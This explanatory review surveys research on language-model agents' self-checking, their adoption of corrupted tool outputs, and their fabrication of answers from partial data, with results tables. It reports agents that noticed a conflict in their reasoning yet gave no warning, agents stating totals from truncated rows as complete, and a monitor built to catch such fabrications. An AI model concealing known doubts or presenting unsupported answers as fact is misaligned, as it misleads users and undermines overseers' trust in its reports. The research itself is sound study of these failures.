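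Self-checking works better when the context contains everything needed for the check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test against the stated conditions. Having the models review their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average, and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On broader reasoning and expert questions, the rate of correct answers becoming wrong reached 13.25% for one model.

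Models can also be less likely to challenge a false claim when it appears in their own reasoning than when it appears elsewhere in their context. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing an identical false statement in different parts of the context. In 30 arithmetic trials, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the statement when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when it appeared in a block labelled as memory. Labelling it as a tool response barely raised that model's rejection rate, though it raised the rate for several others. The study counted only explicit rejections. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling did not make their answers more accurate.

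Agents that can run commands have better ways to check their work, but passing those checks can still be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the result with the agent's own conclusion.

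The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But they caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct just 51.52% of the time.

A pass means so little partly because many first solutions were wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are correct. At roughly these rates, 27 of the 30 correct solutions pass, but so do 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only half of the passing solutions are correct. If 80 of the 100 were correct, about 72 of them would pass along with about 8 wrong ones, and about 90% of the passing solutions would be correct.

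### Checks from outside the model

An outside check is stronger when its result depends on something other than the model's own reading of the problem. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared the same correction method with and without outside tools. The method, Reflexion, has a model write down what went wrong with an attempt and then try again. Without tools, average accuracy across several models fell on five of six sets of questions. With tools, it rose on all six:

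| Questions | No correction | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

The comparison probably makes self-checking look weaker than it is, since Reflexion was designed to work with tools. Self-Refine, another method, improved accuracy on all six sets without tools.

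*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with a separate reviewer, using seven coding models on two benchmarks. In some designs, the harness prompted the agent to recheck its work before finishing. In others, a cheaper model started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and reported problems for the agent to fix.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reviewer raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and total cost by 13% to 25%. The best self-checking design gained 6.0 points, and designs of its type raised cost by 60% to 76%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the best gains were nearly equal (6.6 and 6.2 points). The reviewer added at most 4% to the cost there, compared with about 50% for that type of self-checking.

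In one task, an agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign that COBOL would have left out, which broke the record format. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the official tests. Because every review combined a different model, a fresh context and extra tests, the study cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit.

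For a tool output, the best outside check depends on the likely error:

- Running code shows what a program really does, but only for the cases that somebody tests.
- Recomputing a total catches a mistake in addition. It does not catch a wrong entry in the list.
- Querying the original record catches an outdated or badly copied value, provided the query reaches the original and not the same stored copy.

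For the exchange rate, only the last of these would help. The multiplication was right all along.

An agent must also be able to act on what a check finds. In Luo and colleagues' study, agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they had correctly detected. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that met exact conditions, such as a set number of words. Software listed every remaining fault after each draft, so poor feedback could not explain a failure. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft exactly, so a harness needs to run the check again after each correction and limit the number of attempts.

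## How often agents adopt false tool outputs

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026) measures how often 14 models adopt false outputs from three tools: web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a code executor. The agents often adopted plausible errors from all three, and in many of these cases the same model answered correctly without a tool.

### How the researchers corrupted the tools

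The agents called their tools as usual, and the researchers changed the relevant part of each output before the agent read it.

The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search. A language model rewrote the search results to contain a false answer that was plausible, unrelated or invented. For a question about the current German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", which is correct for a different question in the set. The invented answer was "Teslan Fengrave", who does not exist.

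In the summary task, the agents summarised scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. They could send each title to a second model, which returned a five-sentence summary but never the original text. The researchers either replaced one of the summary's main claims with a false one or added a false claim. In one replacement, a summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

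The code executor ran the agents' programs on 300 arithmetic problems. The harness then changed every number in the output:

false value = ± (true value) × *m* or ± (true value) ÷ *m*, where *m* = 1 + *p*/100

*p* was between 1 and 100 for small errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. If the true value is 200 and *p* is 5, the agent might read 210, 190.5, −210 or −190.5.

The adoption rate is how often an agent that receives false content includes it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

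### Adoption and override rates

| Tool | Error | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Summaries | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Summaries | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Small | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Large | 24.5% | 22.7% |

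No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the small calculation errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rates for both, at 60.4% and 83.4%. Larger models usually adopted fewer errors, and step-by-step reasoning also reduced adoption. For example, it lowered the largest Qwen model's adoption of small calculation errors from 37.9% to 19.2%.

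Agents adopted fewer errors about things they were likely to know. They adopted plausible search errors on 59.7% of questions whose answers never change and on 76.6% of those whose answers change quickly. For summaries of papers, the rate was 24.0% when the paper was published before the models' training ended and 55.4% when it was published afterwards. But models sometimes adopted errors even when they knew the correct answer. All 14 knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading corrupted search results.

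In arithmetic, agents adopted false outputs less often when the error was easy to spot. They adopted 13.0% of small errors in addition and 57.1% of those in logarithms. They adopted 56.3% of small errors when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every corrupted logarithm, including those for problems it had solved correctly without the tool.

The researchers also ran a smaller search test on four stronger models. Each model answered 90 of the questions once without a tool and once with plausible errors in the search results.

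| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the other 14 models, but still high. The test is too small to rank the four models. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The researchers did not test these models with the other two tools or test any later models.

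The override rate varied widely on more complicated tasks. It was 47.3% on search questions that require several facts, 21.4% on word problems with large numbers, and 91.9% on multiple-choice questions about long documents, where the agent relied on another model's report. The last figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the answers that agents were counted as knowing were lucky guesses. Each question had four options, and without the report the agents chose correctly only 40.3% of the time.

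In arithmetic, six models adopted a false number in 40.2% of cases when it came from the code executor, but in 1.8% when the user stated it in the prompt. One possible reason is that the instructions for the code executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem," so an agent that reported its own result might seem to be disobeying. The agent also had a tool in only one of the two conditions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the source. With search results and summaries, models adopted false text about as often from a tool as from the user.

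### Noticing an error without telling the user

Agents often made extra tool calls after receiving false outputs, especially from the code executor, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. The reasoning of two Qwen models, which was available in full, gives more direct evidence. The smaller model adopted a small calculation error in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers included a warning. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 such runs and warned the user in 12.

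Some of these mentions may have been about rounding or formatting, which the researchers also counted as conflicts. The 259 runs in which the model had written down the right number are harder to dismiss.

Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and code answers that adopted an error included a warning to the user about it. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which included one in about half of the search answers in which it adopted an error. Without that model, the figure falls to 1.5%.

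Other models showed fewer signs of noticing a conflict. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned one in 4.1% of the code runs in which it adopted the false output. However, OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and these can omit doubts in the full reasoning.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found the same result in smaller models. Two people read 120 answers that five models gave after receiving an incorrect tool output. None of the answers acknowledged that the output disagreed with what the model had said earlier without the tool.

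### Is adoption a fault?

The argument that these agents rely too much on their tools has four premises:

1. The agent can answer the question correctly without the tool.
2. The tool output conflicts with that answer, which gives the agent a reason to doubt it.
3. An agent with a reason to doubt an output should reject it, check it or report the conflict.
4. The agent instead repeats the output as fact.

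If all four premises are true, the agent has made an avoidable mistake. Apart from some lucky guesses, the override rate covers only cases that satisfy the first two. The experiments also support the fourth, since agents adopted many false outputs and rarely warned anyone. The third premise is the controversial one.

The objection is that agents are meant to trust their tools. Developers connect a model to a search engine because the model's knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date. If the model remembers one chancellor and the search results name another, the government has probably changed. An agent that kept its own answer whenever the two conflicted would lose much of the benefit of the tool.

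*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) is a test based on this view, with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Some tasks can be answered without a tool. In the others, the tool returns a value that the model would not guess, and an agent that ignores this value fails. The best of 19 models used its tools properly in 86.33% of tasks. An agent trained always to prefer its own knowledge would have a low override rate and do badly on the test.

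When a tool output conflicts with the model's own knowledge, which one is right depends on the cause of the conflict. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists several causes, including outdated tool data, false or biased data, and mistakes by the model in choosing or using the tool. In all of these cases the agent should doubt the output. But the model's own knowledge can also be outdated, in which case the agent should accept the output, and the conflict looks the same in the agent's context either way.

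### When deferring is better

Probability gives a rule for choosing between the two answers. Suppose the agent alone is right with probability *a*, the tool is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. Then:

- the probability that only the tool is right is *r*(1 − *a*);
- the probability that only the agent is right is *a*(1 − *r*).

When both are wrong, it makes no difference which answer the agent gives. Deferring to the tool is therefore better when

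*r*(1 − *a*) > *a*(1 − *r*)

The −*ar* on both sides cancels, leaving *r* > *a*. The agent should defer to a more reliable tool, even if the agent is itself very reliable.

Take an agent that is right 90% of the time and give it 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | Tool right 99% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 891 | 630 |
| Only the tool right | 99 | 70 |
| Only the agent right | 9 | 270 |
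| Both wrong | 1 | 30 |

An agent that always defers to the better tool corrects 99 of its own errors and loses 9 right answers, so it gets 990 questions right instead of 900. If it always defers to the worse tool, it corrects 70 errors but loses 270 right answers, and its score falls to 700.

The agent can also check the answer when its own answer and the tool's disagree, which lets it skip the 891 questions on which both are right. With the better tool, they disagree on at most 109 questions, and the tool is wrong on 10 of those. If a check always finds the truth, it is worth making when a wrong answer is worse than about 11 checks. A wrong medical dose or a mistake in a large payment is easily that much worse than a second search. This method works only if the errors are independent. If the model learned a false claim from the same website that the search tool finds, the two answers agree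 and the agent doesn't check.

### What the override rate can show

A high override rate shows that an agent's own knowledge gives little protection when the tool fails, but it does not prove that the agent is irrational. The rate counts only runs in which the tool was wrong, and the agents did not know it was wrong. An agent that always deferred to a tool that is 99% reliable would have an override rate of 100% and would still be following the better policy.

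The harm depends on how often the tool is wrong. If an agent adopts 68.0% of false outputs, a search tool that is wrong 1% of the time would lead to a false answer on about 0.7% of questions, and one that is wrong 30% of the time would do so on about 20%.

The code results should be interpreted with care because a real code executor almost never prints the wrong product of two numbers, so even a model that is good at arithmetic should usually trust it. Errors in the agent's own program are a more realistic danger, but the experiment did not introduce any.

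Adopting an absurd answer is stronger evidence of a fault, because the tool's general reliability does not justify it. A tool that is right 99% of the time is much less likely to be right when it names "11" as the chancellor of Germany. In the example above, the odds favour the better tool by 11 to 1 when exactly one of the two is right. If answers of the wrong kind are 1,000 times as common among the tool's false outputs as among its true ones, such an answer changes the odds to 11 to 1,000, which leaves only about a 1% chance that the tool is right. The agents nevertheless adopted unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases. They also adopted 14.7% of small calculation errors with the sign reversed, which are easy to spot because two positive numbers cannot have a negative product.

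The comparison of *r* and *a* can justify giving the tool's answer but not hiding the disagreement, since a warning takes only a sentence. Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators choose the best response in 100 conflicts, and they generally preferred one that stated the disagreement. An agent that warned about every trivial conflict would annoy its users, but the agents in these experiments warned far less often than that.

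### Tests with both true and false outputs

Researchers have to give an agent both true and false outputs to find out how well it decides when to defer to a tool. Varlamov and colleagues did this with 542 factual questions. They had each model answer without a tool, then showed it an output they knew to be right or wrong.

Four of the five models had been trained to follow instructions, and these mostly followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. They adopted the tool's answer in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but kept their own right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases where the tool was wrong. The models were small and had to answer every question, so some of the right answers they gave up may have been guesses. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its right answer in 21% of cases where the tool was wrong.

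An agent can do worse with a tool that returns bad outputs than with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents correct search results, misleading ones or none. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer.

| Model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
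| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |

From these scores one can estimate how often a search tool can mislead an agent before the agent would be better off without it. If the tool misleads GPT-4o on a share *q* of questions, using it is worthwhile when

65.8(1 − *q*) + 2.8*q* > 52.7

which means that *q* must be below about 21%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which knows less, the limit is about 56%. This is the rule *r* > *a* in another form: the more an agent knows, the more reliable its tools have to be.

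This test is an extreme case because the misleading results continued throughout the task. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score without search results. GPT-4o used nearly all of its eight permitted steps when the results were misleading, so part of its low score may come from fruitless searching rather than from adopting false results.

An agent can adopt a false answer even when its search results also contain true evidence. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to work out answers from business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. Adding one document that directly stated a false answer reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but it searched less after the false document appeared,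 averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers put all of the records and the false document directly into its context, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly, so it could weigh the evidence but usually stopped searching before it had enough.

Deferring to a tool can be reasonable even when the tool is often wrong. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a tool that predicts a paper's subject from its place in a citation network. They divided the papers into three groups by how often a paper's neighbours in the network shared its subject. Across these groups, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the same answer as the tool in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. The tool was right only 30% to 71% of the time, but the model alone was right only 16% to 42% of the time, so copying the tool was more accurate than answering without it.

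The tool could also return a score meant to flag papers it had probably misclassified, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call and never requested the score. Larger models copied the tool more, with average agreement rising from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and Vemuri also tried to find a rule for when to distrust the tool. A second agent, whose tool showed the subjects of neighbouring papers, did better on papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject. A rule that switched to this agent when the neighbours appeared to agree raised accuracy on those papers from 71% to 83%, but lowered it on the others, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. Always choosing correctly between the two agents would have given 65.6%. Deferring when *r* > *a* is hard in practice because the agent has to estimate both numbers for each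 question.

Some models can apply such a rule when given the numbers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. The prompt explains how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so it is possible to calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

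Models often checked too much in this test. In 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Many language models are therefore too cautious, rather than too trusting, when a prompt describes a partner as unreliable and offers a check. The agents in the overreliance study had no such description of their tools.

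### Instructions to the agent

The overreliance study tested three added instructions on six models. COMPARE told the agent to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge before answering. VERIFY told it to run one different check if the two conflicted. DISCLOSE told it to report any conflict and explain its choice. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible or small errors, then accuracy when the tool was right.

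| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| COMPARE | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| VERIFY | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| DISCLOSE | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

COMPARE had the largest effect on search and summaries, but it also made agents reject true information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. VERIFY is the better choice overall because it barely reduced accuracy, but agents using it still adopted 70.0% of the false search results.

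The instructions' effect on search is probably smaller than the table suggests, because they also changed which questions led the agents to a false result. On questions where an agent saw a false result both with and without the instruction, COMPARE lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and VERIFY by 4.0. The figures do not show whether DISCLOSE produced more warnings, which was its main purpose.

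Warnings about unreliable tools have side effects. When Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that its tool might be wrong, the model kept its own correct answers 13 percentage points more often, but it adopted the tool's correct answers 7 points less often. It also became 61 points less likely to decline to answer after a tool call failed outright.

More specific instructions can work much better. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document present from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67. However, the researchers wrote those instructions knowing that the false answer was in a summary, and a developer usually will not know where the next error will appear.

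### Labels on tool outputs

The overreliance study also attached labels to the false search results and told the agents to consider them. Labels that named a source had little effect, whether the source was a news agency or a social media site. Mean adoption was 75.4% with no label, 72.4% with "Wikipedia", 72.2% with "Reuters", 72.0% with "Reddit" and 71.1% with "X".

Labels that directly stated reliability had a slightly larger effect. Adoption was 70.3% when the label gave the reliability as low and 74.9% when it gave it as high. When agents were not instructed to consider the labels, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect. Correct results were not labelled, so the effect of wrongly marking a good result as unreliable is unknown.

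A document's style can matter more than a label. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim on 54.3% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the claim came from a hesitant anonymous forum post. The rate was 84.0% when the claim came from a trade publication and about the same (82.7%) when it came from an official audit report.

### Training and steering

The researchers in the overreliance study tried four ways of training models to resist false search results:

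- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate successful runs, in this case runs with correct tool outputs.
- Fine-tuning with recovery adds runs in which an agent resisted a false output.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows a model pairs of responses to the same false output and trains it to prefer the one that resists.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewards correct answers, whether the outputs are true or false.

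The table gives the change in adoption, followed by the change in accuracy with correct results, both in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

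Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and the reductions were small. A fifth method, distillation, trained Gemma-4-12B on signals from a teacher model. It slightly increased adoption and lowered accuracy when tool results were correct from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. The experiments were small, with 258 example runs for fine-tuning with recovery and 327 pairs for DPO, so training on a larger scale might work better.

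Varlamov and colleagues had more success with one model. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on both true and false tool outputs raised the share of its own right answers that it kept by 17.0 percentage points, and the share of the tool's right answers that it adopted by 5.6 points. The same training made Mistral-7B less likely to adopt tool outputs, whether they were right or wrong. The share of its own right answers that it kept rose by 41.8 points, but the share of the tool's right answers that it adopted fell by 27.6 points.

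Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. The overreliance study measured the average difference between a model's internal activity after false calculations and after correct ones, then added a multiple of this difference as the model wrote its answer. At a low strength, this lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false outputs from 23% to 29%, without reducing its accuracy when outputs were correct. At the highest strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model answered only 10% of problems correctly even when the tool was right. For Gemma-4-31B, the low strength reduced adoption from 28% to 25% but also reduced accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%.

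Gemma's result shows why the adoption rate alone is a poor measure of a remedy. An agent that rejects a false output still needs a correct answer from somewhere else. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that repeats each search and rejects inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all of the misleading results and let none through in the measured cases, but the answers improved only a little. Without those results, the model had to answer from its own knowledge, which was often not good enough.

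## Incomplete data accepted as complete

An agent had to report total revenue. Its tool returned only half the rows, with no error message, and the agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give this as a case of silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying or reporting a problem. The agent correctly added the rows it had, but it wrongly assumed that it had all of them and presented that assumption to the user as fact by writing "across all rows".

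Some of Gurram's agents invented answers when they had no data. This is a different fault from accepting incomplete data as complete, and a log of tool calls is enough to reveal it. Gurram also cites work on signed receipts for tool calls, which can reveal when an agent refers to a call that never happened. In the revenue case the call did happen, so its receipt would be genuine.

An agent that cannot get the data can also report the failure honestly. The user still has no total, but knows it is missing and can look for it elsewhere.

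Kaynar and colleagues use the term "fabrication" for any final answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values. The term covers both an invented total and a total correctly summed from too few rows.

### How the study made tools fail

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its agents have eight tools, for reading files, writing files, listing folders, checking whether a file exists, running shell commands, querying databases, making web requests and doing arithmetic. The files and databases are real, and the operating system itself blocks agents from opening forbidden files. A local web server returns fixed replies so runs are comparable.

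The shortest solution to each of the 30 tasks takes between two and seven tool calls. Every task has a known correct answer and a second route to it, in case the first one fails.

In each faulted run, the software makes a particular call fail in one of nine ways. Three of the faults are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six persist, so the agent has to get the data another way or report that it is unavailable.

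The paper calls one of these persistent faults "partial success". The tool returns a degraded result that looks normal, and does so again if the agent repeats the call. The fault drops rows from tables but rescales the numbers in replies from the web server, so not every case in this category is strictly truncation.

The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limit of 20 steps. Each agent attempted every task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 overall.

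Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one and graded it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. Two further models graded a sample of 216 runs in the same way and agreed on 94%. They had agreed on only 67% when classifying the agent's behaviour instead, for example as drifting from the task or retrying in a loop.

The name "honest failure" is generous for the third grade, which includes runs that produced no answer and answers that mentioned a results file without stating the result.

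### How often the agents fabricated

| Agent | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A developer who compared only their success rates would miss this difference. The study did not test the strongest models as agents, and they may well do better.

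The results also varied a lot with the type of fault:

| Fault | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
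| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Partial success led to more fabrication than any other fault for every agent, including DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 27.2% of those runs.

The pooled figure of 38.3% probably understates the danger of degraded data, because the fault did not take effect in 101 of the 324 partial-success runs. In 17 of those, the agent never made the targeted call, and in 84 the call returned something the fault could not degrade, such as a single row. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the fabrication rate in those runs was about 56%.

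Agents gave few correct answers after permission errors, partly because the researchers had blocked them from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. They calculate that fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. These figures support that ranking, but both are small, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the particular task or chance.

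### Changing only the returned content

The nine faults affect different tools and tasks, and some go away on a retry. The paper also gives no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so the agents might have given some of the wrong answers anyway.

A second experiment addresses most of this by making the same calls fail persistently on 27 tasks and changing only what the tool returned.

| Returned content | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
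|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial result | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated answers more than twice as often when they received partial data as when they received a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The rates were close for Llama-3.1-8B, at 37% and 33%, so that agent often fabricated even when a refusal indicated that the data was missing.

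The agents were also correct more often when they got no data than when they got partial data. They honestly reported failure about as often in both cases, so the refusal didn't simply make them give up. It seems to have led many of them to the second route, which agents with partial data had no obvious reason to try.

### What the retry counts can show

One might expect an agent to fabricate after repeated failures, when it is running out of steps. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite pattern for persistent faults:

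| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 19.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 10.9% | 82.2% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that agents invent answers under pressure, but they do not show that retrying makes an agent more honest. The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. A truncated result does not visibly fail, so nearly all of the partial-success runs must be in the first row, where they raise the fabrication rate. Without them, that rate would be about 15%. For permission and login errors alone, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

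A separate count gives better evidence of silent ingestion. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether this helped. More repeats were unlikely to help much with this fault, because each one returned degraded data again.

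### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured more directly whether agents notice a fault. Six models worked on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, in 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool call returned either an error message or a plausible but false result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

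The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a false result. The second figure is inflated, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If the same background rate applied to the runs with false results, the agents noticed only about 44% of those results.

The three kinds of error message (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) gave almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though they require different responses. An agent can notice an error just by reading the message, but to notice a missing item it has to compare the list with something else, such as an earlier, longer version.

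In many tasks, the agent has no other data to check a tool's output against. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that in fault tests generally, later tool calls may reveal the true state in time, too late or never, and that this can differ between two runs with the same fault and the same outcome. The fabrication rate in Kaynar and colleagues' study therefore counts both agents that overlooked contrary evidence and agents that never received any. Every task in that study had a second route to the answer, but an agent that did not take it would not have learned that rows were missing.

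An evaluation can also miss a false result that the agent did not detect. In Kraishan's runs, agents that received such a result left the simulated environment in the expected state 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without a fault. This measure covers only what agents changed, such as bookings and files, so it does not catch a wrong figure in a message to the user, such as a report of $32,000 in revenue.

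### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to catch fabrications. It uses a stronger model than any of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has two parts. After the first error in a run, the model reviews every further step and can send the agent up to five corrections. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies a staged check:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
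2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ. This happens before any objection from stage 1, because a correct total may appear in no tool output.
4. If the answer has passed so far, the model checks whether it addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

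After an objection, the agent may revise its answer once, which limits the harm from mistaken objections. An early version simply asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

The first stage passes an answer if at least one value matches, even if several other figures in it are invented.

| Outcome | No monitor | Without stage 4 | Full monitor |
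|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabrication after partial success | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

With the full monitor, every agent fabricated less often. The smaller Llama agent's rate of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and the larger one's rose from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

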